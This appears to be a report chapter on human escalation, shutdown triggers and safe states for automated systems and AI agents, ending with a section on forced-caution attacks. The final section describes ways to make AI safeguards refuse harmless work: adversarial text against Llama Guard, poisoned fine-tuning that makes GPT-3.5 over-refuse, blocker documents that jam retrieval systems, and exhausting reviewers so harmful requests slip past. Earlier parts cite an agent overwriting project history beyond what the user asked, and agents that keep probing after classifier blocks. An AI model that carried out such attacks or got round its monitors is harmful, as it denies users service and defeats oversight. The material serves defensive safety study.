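When the auto mode classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. The pause is an escalation for routine actions, which move from allow to ask on the caution scale. The prompt also works as a release for blocked actions, because the user can approve them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, this approval switches auto mode back on.

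The limit of three consecutive blocks is a sensible trigger. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4 percent of harmless actions, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, so three consecutive blocks suggest a common cause. The agent may be repeatedly attempting something forbidden, or the classifier may lack some fact about the user's systems. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context.

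If so, most of these escalations are false alarms, and they go to the same people who approve 97 percent of ordinary prompts. A user may pay more attention to a rare prompt that follows several visible blocks, but Anthropic gives no figures on how people answer these escalations.

When the agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's earlier article says such a run ends when it reaches the limit. In the current version, the action stays blocked and the agent continues working. This avoids losing a long job to a few false alarms, but it also lets an agent looking for a way around the classifier keep trying.

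### Hospital alarms and air traffic alerts

Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which the researchers put at 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurses with research training examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8 percent of them false.

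Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment. Some of the most serious alarms latched, sounding until a clinician silenced them, and a patient brushing their teeth could set off such an alarm.

Drew and colleagues measured the alarms but not nurses' responses to them. They link alarm load to harm through other evidence, including a patient's death that came to public attention in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but no staff on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

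*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) recorded how nurses responded to alarms before and after they received a manual on managing them. It counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Before the manual, nurses responded effectively to 38.9 percent of alarms. They silenced, ignored or switched off the others without investigating, or reacted late. This shows that neglect is common, but not that a high number of alarms causes it. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers still lack evidence of how strongly alarm load and fatigue are related, and do not agree on how to measure fatigue.

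Results differ in air traffic control. Controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 such alerts to see whether frequent false ones lead to a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore true alerts or respond late. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

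The US Federal Aviation Administration asked for research on safety alerts after incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The resulting report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. At centres handling aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62 percent of conflict alerts, yet none of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers acted on a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning that the software followed its rules correctly but the alert was not useful to controllers. They warn that so many useless alerts may desensitise people.

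The two studies are more consistent than their percentages suggest, because an alert about a real conflict is still a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with it. The controller's silence in such a case doesn't show inattention. Wickens also commented on the agency's data analysis, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The settings probably differ mainly in how much people know about the danger apart from the alert. Controllers already follow the aircraft on radar as part of their job, and the alert is a backup. A programmer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of another task may know nothing about the command beyond what the prompt shows. Nurses fall in between, since they know their patients but often have to walk to the bedside to check whether an alarm is real.

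The share of false alarms matters too. About half of the alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true, compared with about one in nine of the heart-rhythm alarms in the hospital, so the Wickens finding may not apply where almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from one West African system to be false. Harmful actions by agents are rare, so the share of false alarms will usually be closer to the West African system's.

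These comparisons can't isolate a single cause because the settings also differ in training, personal responsibility and the number of alarms each person receives. The comparisons still suggest that a reviewer of agent actions needs to see what the agent has been doing, because a stream of isolated yes-or-no questions removes the advantage that controllers have.

### The San Francisco power cut

Escalation can also fail when reviewers are attentive but too many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked a remote employee to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals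 that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m. Dark traffic signals caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, and drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of them. Heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of these stops, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number caused by slow confirmations.

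Such a surge is hard to predict from a normal workload. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43. That can be ample when cars send requests at unrelated times, but a power cut can make many cars send them at once. If staffing in December was similar and only a tenth of the 829 cars had sent a request in the same minute, there would have been more requests than staff on duty worldwide.

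The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, as one would expect if a backlog outlasted its cause. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. At a later hearing, summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo attributed the hotline's slow answers to the surge in requests.

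Waymo introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. It has since arranged to tell cars directly about a regional power cut, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director saying that cars with this information need not contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. The company evidently believes its cars can handle these intersections alone. Waymo's accounts do not include how often staff told a car to wait, a figure that would show how much safety the confirmations added.

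The fix covers the kind of emergency that has already happened. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so cars might need human help with many different problems at once and have fewer ways to request it.

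### Under- and over-escalation in mental-health chatbots

A chatbot that discusses mental health has to decide when a conversation calls for a crisis response. If it misses a suicidal user or responds too weakly, it under-escalates. If it treats a figure of speech as an emergency, it over-escalates, and the user may stop confiding in it.

Researchers at the health company Sword Health tested a safety layer for this decision, described in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026). A small classifier reads the conversation, and a reasoning model checks whatever the classifier flags. If both find a risk of self-harm or harm to others, the layer instructs the chatbot to give a crisis reply, such as asking about the danger and suggesting a helpline. Escalation here changes what the chatbot writes but does not bring in a person.

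The researchers generated 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. Five psychologists judged whether each one involved risk and, if so, how well the chatbot had responded. The table gives the estimated share of each kind of response in risky conversations.

| Chatbot | Safety layer | Proper escalation | Under-escalation | Over-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | Off | 62.9% | 31.5% | 3.9% |
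| GPT-5-chat | On | 88.5% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 28.3% | 63.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 87.5% | 4.3% | 8.1% |

Under-escalation fell sharply for both chatbots, while the small rises in over-escalation could be due to chance. But the psychologists rated escalation only in conversations where at least one of them had seen a risk, not in safe conversations, where most over-escalation would happen.

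Its detection figures give a rough idea of how large that problem could be. The layer correctly identified 92 percent of risky conversations and 85 percent of safe ones. If one real conversation in 100 involved risk, then out of 1,000 conversations the layer would flag about nine of the ten risky ones and about 149 of the 990 safe ones. If each flag instead went to a clinician for ten minutes, review would take more than 26 hours. The true number of false alarms could be lower, because ordinary conversations may be easier to recognise as safe than the test material, which came from accounts of mental-health problems.

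Clinicians also disagree about whether many flags are justified. The psychologists agreed well on whether a conversation involved risk, but only moderately on whether a response was appropriate. When the researchers required a majority of psychologists, rather than just one, to see a risk, the share of harm-to-others flags that counted as correct fell from 84 to 55 percent. Counting any single expert's concern as a risk makes sense where a missed risk can be fatal, but it also makes over-escalation look rarer.

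Another weakness is that the layer flagged the risk at least one message later than the psychologists did in about 35 percent of the risky conversations tested. Whether the delay matters depends on what the chatbot wrote in the meantime.

### Reducing the load on reviewers

Automated first review is the remedy with the best evidence, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Auto mode's classifier has a fast first stage that wrongly flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions and a slower second stage that reviews the flagged actions, reducing the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also increases the number of misses. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6 percent and the two stages together missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly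 be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

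Automated review can also select the cases that people see. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. In the earlier example, automatically approving 90 percent of the 1,000 escalations would cut the daily work from 33 hours to a little over three. If the tool approved no harmful actions, up to one in ten of the remaining cases would be harmful instead of one in 100, so reviewers would have more reason to read each one. Vorwerck gives no error rates for Nuro's tool, so its effect on safety is unknown.

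Batching replaces many small questions with one larger one. Waymo's regional instruction does this for dark traffic lights, and a plan in Claude Code does it for a series of commands. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it does not show that people notice the dangerous step in a plan. Batching also makes mistakes more serious, because a wrong regional instruction affects every car that receives it, rather than the one car put at risk when Waymo's staff wrongly clear a single junction.

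Experts support ranking alerts by urgency, but there is less experimental evidence for it. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more conspicuous as a conflict gets closer, and a snooze function that brings a suppressed alert back if the situation changes, but they did not test either. Ranking helps most when reviewers can't look at everything. Suppose ten of 1,000 escalations involve harmful actions and reviewers have time to check 300. If they choose at random, they will see about three of the ten. A good ranking would put most of the ten near the top, but a harmful action that the software wrongly rates as safe would go to the bottom, and reviewers might never see it.

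Hospitals have tried many ways to reduce alarms, but the research is thin. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of what nurses can do, found only nine eligible studies, with mixed designs. The manual mentioned earlier raised effective responses from 38.9 to 46.9 percent, so more than half of alarms still received no effective response. Cutting alarms too far can also do harm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), an experiment on people handling two tasks with imperfect alerts, systems prone to misses hurt performance, while a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task.

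The argument for a review budget, which caps the number of cases each person receives, is mainly arithmetic. A reviewer who is busy for 80 percent of an eight-hour shift can complete 192 two-minute reviews, so a company with 1,000 escalations a day needs at least five or six reviewers or a less sensitive check. The Claude Code test suggests that attention may fade well before 192 reviews, but it did not compare people with and without a cap. A caution-only design has to hold or refuse cases above the cap, because if it allowed them, anyone who filled the reviewers' quota, by accident or on purpose, could get the next action through without a person seeing it.

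## Shutdown triggers and the need for a safe state

A shutdown trigger stops a system without waiting for a reviewer. It consists of a signal, a threshold, a delay before the stop takes effect, an action, and the state the action leaves the system in. When a filter refuses a chat request, the delay and the final state hardly matter, because the refusal takes effect at once and leaves nothing unfinished. They matter much more for a moving machine or an agent in the middle of a job. RiskGate's trigger, for example, has a clear signal, threshold and action, but the final state depends on what the agent was doing when it lost its tools.

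Stopping is cautious only if the system can reach a safe state in time, meaning a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. A parked car is usually in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has to land to reach one.

### How early a trigger has to act

The stopping distance in the rover example, v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a, leaves out the trigger's delay. If t seconds pass between the sensor reading and the moment a car's brakes take hold, the total is

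vt + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 50 metres to stop, 10 during the delay and 40 while braking. If the trigger fires 40 metres from a wall, only 30 metres remain when braking starts, and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. If the trigger fires a tenth of a second before impact, the car doesn't slow at all, because it hits the wall before braking starts. At twice the speed, the car needs 180 metres to stop.

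A car that can only brake can be 40 metres from a wall and already unable to avoid hitting it. Control engineers therefore distinguish failure from the states that inevitably lead to it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the safe set consists of the remaining states, from which some course of action still avoids failure. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a later disaster unavoidable. A monitor that checks only for broken rules will intervene too late in such cases.

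A safety filter works much like the Simplex architecture, with a fallback controller in the trusted role. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the filter's guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state that the fallback can keep safe. A weaker fallback also makes the filter intervene more often. If the brakes can slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², the trigger has to fire at 90 metres instead of 50, and it will stop many drivers who were about to turn off anyway. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a safe switch also needs enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays.

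In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) say that a backup manoeuvre must reach a known safe region within a fixed time, break no constraint on the way, and then keep the system there. They add that needless interventions often happen because filters test whether the backup would be safe rather than whether the current plan would.

Suppose a car's only backup is to brake, and its route crosses a railway line. One design, model predictive shielding, lets the car continue only if it could start braking after the next control interval and still stop somewhere safe. Near the line, braking then would stop the car on the tracks, so the car halts before the crossing and never gets across. Another design, gatekeeper, also tests later times for switching to the backup, so it can let the car drive across and brake on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows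 the planned action wherever model predictive shielding does, and it can do so in more places, but it has to predict the car's own behaviour further ahead.

Once a car is on railway tracks, the cautious action is to keep driving. The braking example in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) assumes instead that braking harder or sooner never reduces the safety margin. That is true if the margin is the distance to an obstacle ahead. It can fail when the car would stop somewhere dangerous, so a stricter response is not always safer.

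### Guardrails that recover instead of refusing

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) apply the control-theory account to agents that run on language models. They argue that refusing to act is not always safe, since an agent that stops steering a fast car near an obstacle can cause a crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates whether a proposed action would still leave a way to avoid failure, and substitutes its own action if it would not.

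ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator. A function ℓ measures the distance from failure, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a state z is

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

that is, the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to stay away. If V is negative, even the best policy fails at some point. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more.

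In the driving test, the agent reads a text description of where the car and the obstacles are, then chooses how to steer. The table shows how often the car reached its goal or failed when each guardrail steered. The two "one-step" guardrails learned from a verdict on each action rather than from what happened later.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
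| One-step, verdicts based on full access | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step, verdicts from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Three other untrained models reached the goal in 22 to 23 percent of runs. ReGuard is a small model with about a billion parameters, so its lead shows how much training on consequences can add. That lead is little evidence of how it would compare with today's strongest models, which Pandya and colleagues did not test. ReGuard mostly erred by being too permissive. It recognised 99 percent of the actions it could recover from, but only 56 percent of those it could not.

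Pandya and colleagues then let other models drive and used the guardrails only to intervene. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and stopped the agent when it predicted one. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the agent also ended the simulation before the crash, whereas a real car would have kept rolling. It did not increase the share of runs that reached the goal compared with using no guardrail. Giving Llama Guard a recovery policy did not help much either, because by the time it predicted a crash, recovery was already impossible. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models.

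The shopping test shows how an agent can leave the safe set without any visible mistake. The agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. In one run, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded agent first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have succeeded. It then removed a $14.47 item, which lowered the total but made failure certain. Its best option was then to use its last two removals on the two most expensive items, which would have left $50.99. The agent finished at $118.98, while ReGuard brought the same cart down to $40.94.

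ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and the unguarded agent succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank them. The test also makes halting look worse than it would be in most shops, where an agent can decline to check out.

In the last test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, which was another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. For a driver that followed only advice it rated as urgent, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action in these runs, so the test measures only how well it phrased the advice. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly, and few such simulators exist for the office work that most software agents do.

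### Halting or steering a reply

A chatbot's reply is easier to stop than a car. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses the same theory to predict whether a reply will turn offensive. After each token (a word or part of a word), a monitor reads the model's internal state and estimates how offensive the reply will get at its worst if the model continues. The system can then halt the reply or steer it by sampling small changes to the internal state and applying the one with the best predicted outcome.

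On Llama2-7b, the more cautious version of the monitor correctly classified 98.5 percent of offensive replies and 75 percent of harmless ones. Karnik and Bansal report that it gives 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average. A rival method flagged every offensive reply, but also more than 99 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 replies would turn offensive, a rate within the range they measured for this model, halting every reply the monitor flagged would stop about 98 of the offensive replies and cut short 225 of the 900 harmless ones.

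With steering, a false alarm does less harm because the user still gets a complete answer. But steering stops fewer offensive replies. Across five models, it repaired 54 to 85 percent of replies that would otherwise have been offensive. The classifier used to train the monitor also scored these results, so an independent judge might find fewer repairs. Some of the steered text makes little sense, such as a question about how it feels to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

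For an offensive joke, silence is a good safe state, so halting is the more reliable choice. Halting is a worse choice when the user needs an answer. In one of Karnik and Bansal's examples, a patient talks about stabbing themselves and asks how to do it. The unguarded model suggests a method, while the steered model asks why the patient wants to do this. A halt would prevent the dangerous advice but leave the patient without a reply, so a designer would do better to write a crisis reply in advance. Karnik and Bansal tested only for offensive language and did not measure how well their system handles such cases.

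### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events that followed, using two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of the taxi, which was moving at 8.2 m/s (18.4 mph). By the braking formula, stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², which a car can manage on a dry road. The investigators also found that immediate braking would have avoided contact. The taxi sent its braking command half a second later. Assuming the pedestrian had not moved, she was then about two metres away, and stopping in time would have taken about 17 m/s², roughly twice what tyres allow, so the taxi had left the safe set before it started to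 brake.

A self-driving Cruise taxi ran over a pedestrian and stopped, then started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response to a collision according to the type of collision, and in many cases pulled the car out of traffic. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the manoeuvre had already begun.

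The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee minimal risk. Pulling over is safer than standing in traffic if nobody is under the car, so Cruise's ranking of the two responses depended on a fact that its software had got wrong.

Another trigger ended the dragging. The taxi detected a spinning wheel 3.8 seconds after the impact, entered a degraded mode at 5.8 seconds and stopped at 8.8 seconds. Without this trigger, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The signal was good, but the taxi still took five seconds to stop after detecting the spinning wheel, partly because the degraded mode slowed it gradually.

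Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. He suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly. Cruise's updated software would have kept the taxi where it was. Staying put would have been right in this case, though it could be wrong for a car that has stopped on a railway crossing.

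### Repeated corrections in the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX, shows what can happen when an automatic correction works in one direction and repeats, although it was neither AI nor a shutdown trigger. It adjusted how the controls felt when the aircraft's nose was high relative to the oncoming air. If a sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. Once the reading fell, it moved the stabiliser back.

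When a faulty sensor kept reporting a steep angle, MCAS could only push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel. But FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, found that releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser further, whatever its current position, so several pushes could move it beyond what the pilots could correct with the control column.

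On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died. A similar sequence preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157 people.

According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted push and respond correctly. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the sensor fault, so the test pilots did not face the airspeed, altitude and stall warnings that the fault set off in the real cockpits. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed.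 Crews could stop MCAS, but safety depended on them working out how while several alarms were going off. The Indonesian investigators, whose findings World of Aviation reproduced, also listed the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It allows one nose-down push per event and caps the total movement, so the pilots can always control the aircraft with the column alone. Requiring two sensors to agree is the reverse of the strictest-wins rule, but it makes sense here because a needless push was far more dangerous than a missing one. In tests, the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the regulations even with MCAS switched off, so doing nothing was an acceptable fallback.

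### Agents halted partway through a job

Many software jobs pass through intermediate states that are meant to be temporary. Suppose a trigger stops an agent after it has copied 600,000 of a million customer records to a new database. If the company's website already saves new orders there, neither database is complete. If an agent is stopped after charging a card but before creating the order, the customer has paid but has no order, and a second agent that restarts the job may charge the card again. Stopping an agent after it has switched off a server's firewall to install a security update leaves the server more exposed than before the job began.

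A checkpoint is a saved state in which the work is consistent and can safely stay as it is. After an alarm, the system can either return to the last checkpoint or let the agent continue to the next. If checkpoints are 20 minutes apart, then on average returning loses 10 minutes of work, while continuing gives an agent that an attacker may control 10 more minutes of access. Returning is usually better when the agent itself is the suspect, provided that a separate program does it. Databases do this for short jobs by grouping changes into a transaction and undoing all of them if the job stops before the end.

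Returning to a checkpoint does not recall an email or reverse a settled payment. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing steps that are easy to undo:

- The agent leaves the old database complete and in use until the new one has passed its checks.
- It places a hold on the customer's card, which expires unless someone confirms the payment.
- It opens the firewall for ten minutes only, after which the firewall closes by itself.

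These measures make it safe to stop even if no working agent is left to clean up. Irreversible steps should come last, directly after a check, so that halting earlier only delays the task.

Where neither method works, the system has to hand the job to a person or a simpler program. The recipient needs to know which steps are finished, which remain and how soon they must be done. If the server has to be protected within an hour and the engineer on duty takes two hours to respond, handover does not provide a safe state.

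All these measures except automatic expiry need something that can still act after the halt. A program that restores a database needs permission to write to it, so it has more power than a caution-only override. If it misdiagnoses the problem, its recovery can cause new damage, as happened with Cruise's pull-over. One way to limit the risk is to let the program restore only states it recorded before the alarm. It can then still lose recent work, but it cannot take any action the agent might have suggested.

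### One action, one session or the whole fleet

A trigger can block one action, end one agent's session or halt every copy of the system. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and a harmful action costs $5,000. A wider halt costs roughly the same whether or not the alarm is correct, because the other work stops either way. The halt is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss the halt would prevent, exceeds the cost of halting. The costs in the table are invented to illustrate this comparison.

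| What stops | Cost of the halt | Loss prevented if the alarm is correct | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| One session | $100 | $5,000 | 2% |
| All copies for an hour, fault in one copy | $100,000 | $5,000 | Never worthwhile |
| All copies for an hour, same fault in every copy | $100,000 | $5,000,000 | 2% |

How much to shut down depends on the cause. A suspicious payment may call for blocking that one action, while an instruction planted in an agent's memory calls for ending the session, since the next action may be harmful too. A fault in the model or its software calls for halting every copy.

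Fleet-wide triggers also have many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 1,000 copies takes 100 actions an hour, the fleet takes 100,000, and a check with one false alarm per million actions would halt the whole fleet about once every ten hours. Requiring alarms from three copies within the same hour would reduce this to about once in nine months, if false alarms were independent. They may not be, because one unusual but harmless input can reach many copies. Waiting for a third alarm also gives a real fault more time to do damage.

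All 950 of Cruise's driverless systems shared the same defective software, but the company kept its cars on the road after the crash, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. Cruise paused the fleet 24 days later, two days after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. A small fleet would take a long time to drive that far, which gives some support to the chief executive's view. But the estimate was not ready until the day of the pause, so the company had kept driving for more than three weeks without knowing the risk.

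Every 737 MAX likewise had the same design. About a week after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure but did not ground the aircraft. It grounded them in March 2019, three days after the second crash, when flight data linked the two accidents. The grounding lasted 20 months. Halting the fleet after the first crash would have been very expensive, but it would have prevented the second. The cheaper revised procedure relied on pilots responding quickly, which had already failed once.

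A fleet-wide halt also needs a safe state for each copy. A grounding order provides one, because aircraft in the air can land before it takes full effect. An operator can stop software agents in a similar way, by first blocking new jobs, then giving each running agent a few minutes to reach a checkpoint, and finally cutting off any that have not reached one. If the agents may be under an attacker's control, the operator has to skip the grace period and restore their work from earlier checkpoints.

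## Attacks that force a system to be cautious

If one alarm can halt a whole fleet, an outsider who learns how to raise that alarm can halt the fleet too. A caution-only override gives attackers no new permissions, but someone who only wants the work to stop may still gain a lot from triggering it. In a forced-caution attack, an attacker deliberately triggers a safety layer to deny service or degrade it. Possible aims include:

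- blocking a particular user or a competitor's agent;
- silencing a source, such as a collection of bad reviews, by making systems refuse whenever they read it;
- pushing work to a weaker model that may be easier to fool, for example by planting text about biology in a file that a filter reads;
- exhausting reviewers, so that a harmful request gets less attention or none;
- getting the safeguard switched off, since people who face constant interruptions tend to bypass the checks.

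### False alarms on demand

An early demonstration came in October 2024, with the first version of *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025). The researchers added short text, often only about 30 characters, to harmless requests and counted how many the safeguard then rejected. In their scenario, the attacker alters a prompt template, the standard text that a user's software wraps around each request. That requires a flaw in the software or a user who installs a bad template.

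The table shows results for text meant to work on many kinds of request, from mathematics to general questions. Each range spans the results for different positions of the text within the request.

| Safeguard | What the attacker could do | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Read the model's weights | 53.5–96.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Read the model's weights | 79.6–97.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Read the model's weights | 83.5–98.8% |
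| Vicuna | Read the model's weights | 94.3–99.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only send requests | 51.3–86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only send requests | 15.5–52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Only send requests | 12.0–15.5% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to force into blocking requests than the last. GPT-4o was the most resistant. Text developed against Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8 percent of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7 percent. GPT-4o's hidden weights can't fully explain its resistance, because Llama Guard 3 did much worse when its weights were also hidden. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protected it, but they did not test this.

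A different attack corrupted the model itself by training it on a few poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4 percent of harmless requests, or 77.8 percent in a version of the attack that also added an innocent-looking trigger sentence to each request. GPT-4o refused 2.3 and 12.5 percent, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences on the open models. One randomly alters each request before the safeguard reads it, and the other adds protective text. Both reduced the attack's success but made the safeguard less accurate. In the worst cases, it caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and flagged more than 10 percent of harmless ones.

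The main limit on this attack is that it requires the ability to change files on a user's computer, and someone with that access could shut the program down instead. Zhang and colleagues reply that a stream of refusals is harder to recognise as an attack than a shutdown.

### Planted documents and web pages

Many systems read text that anyone can write, which makes it much easier to force them to be cautious. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for documents related to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) added a single "blocker" document to such collections. It counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the document was added but not afterwards.

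One document jammed between 28 and 73 percent of questions on six small and medium-sized open models, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of refusal the attacker aimed for. Documents made for those models jammed at most 13 percent of questions on eight larger ones. When the researchers targeted three larger models directly, they jammed one to three questions out of ten. The attacker has to know how the user will word the question, which is realistic when a company uses the same questionnaire repeatedly. A business could use the attack to keep bad reviews out of a summary, and the refusal would give users no claims to fact-check.

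Shafran and colleagues report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. The evidence is thin. It rests largely on a comparison of three models, and the rankings from several other safety benchmarks did not match how the models ranked in vulnerability.

Defences against jamming worked better than those for Llama Guard. A filter for unnatural text separated most planted documents from real ones, though an attacker could try to write more natural documents. Rewording the question cut the jamming rate to between 2 and 16 percent. With rewording, the system failed to answer 5 to 14 percent of the questions it had answered before, but answered 6 to 10 percent of those it had not. SecAlign, a training method that teaches models to ignore instructions inside supplied data, reduced jamming from 25–60 percent to 5–20 percent in a test with 20 questions. A related method, StruQ, made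 the attack more successful in eight of nine settings.

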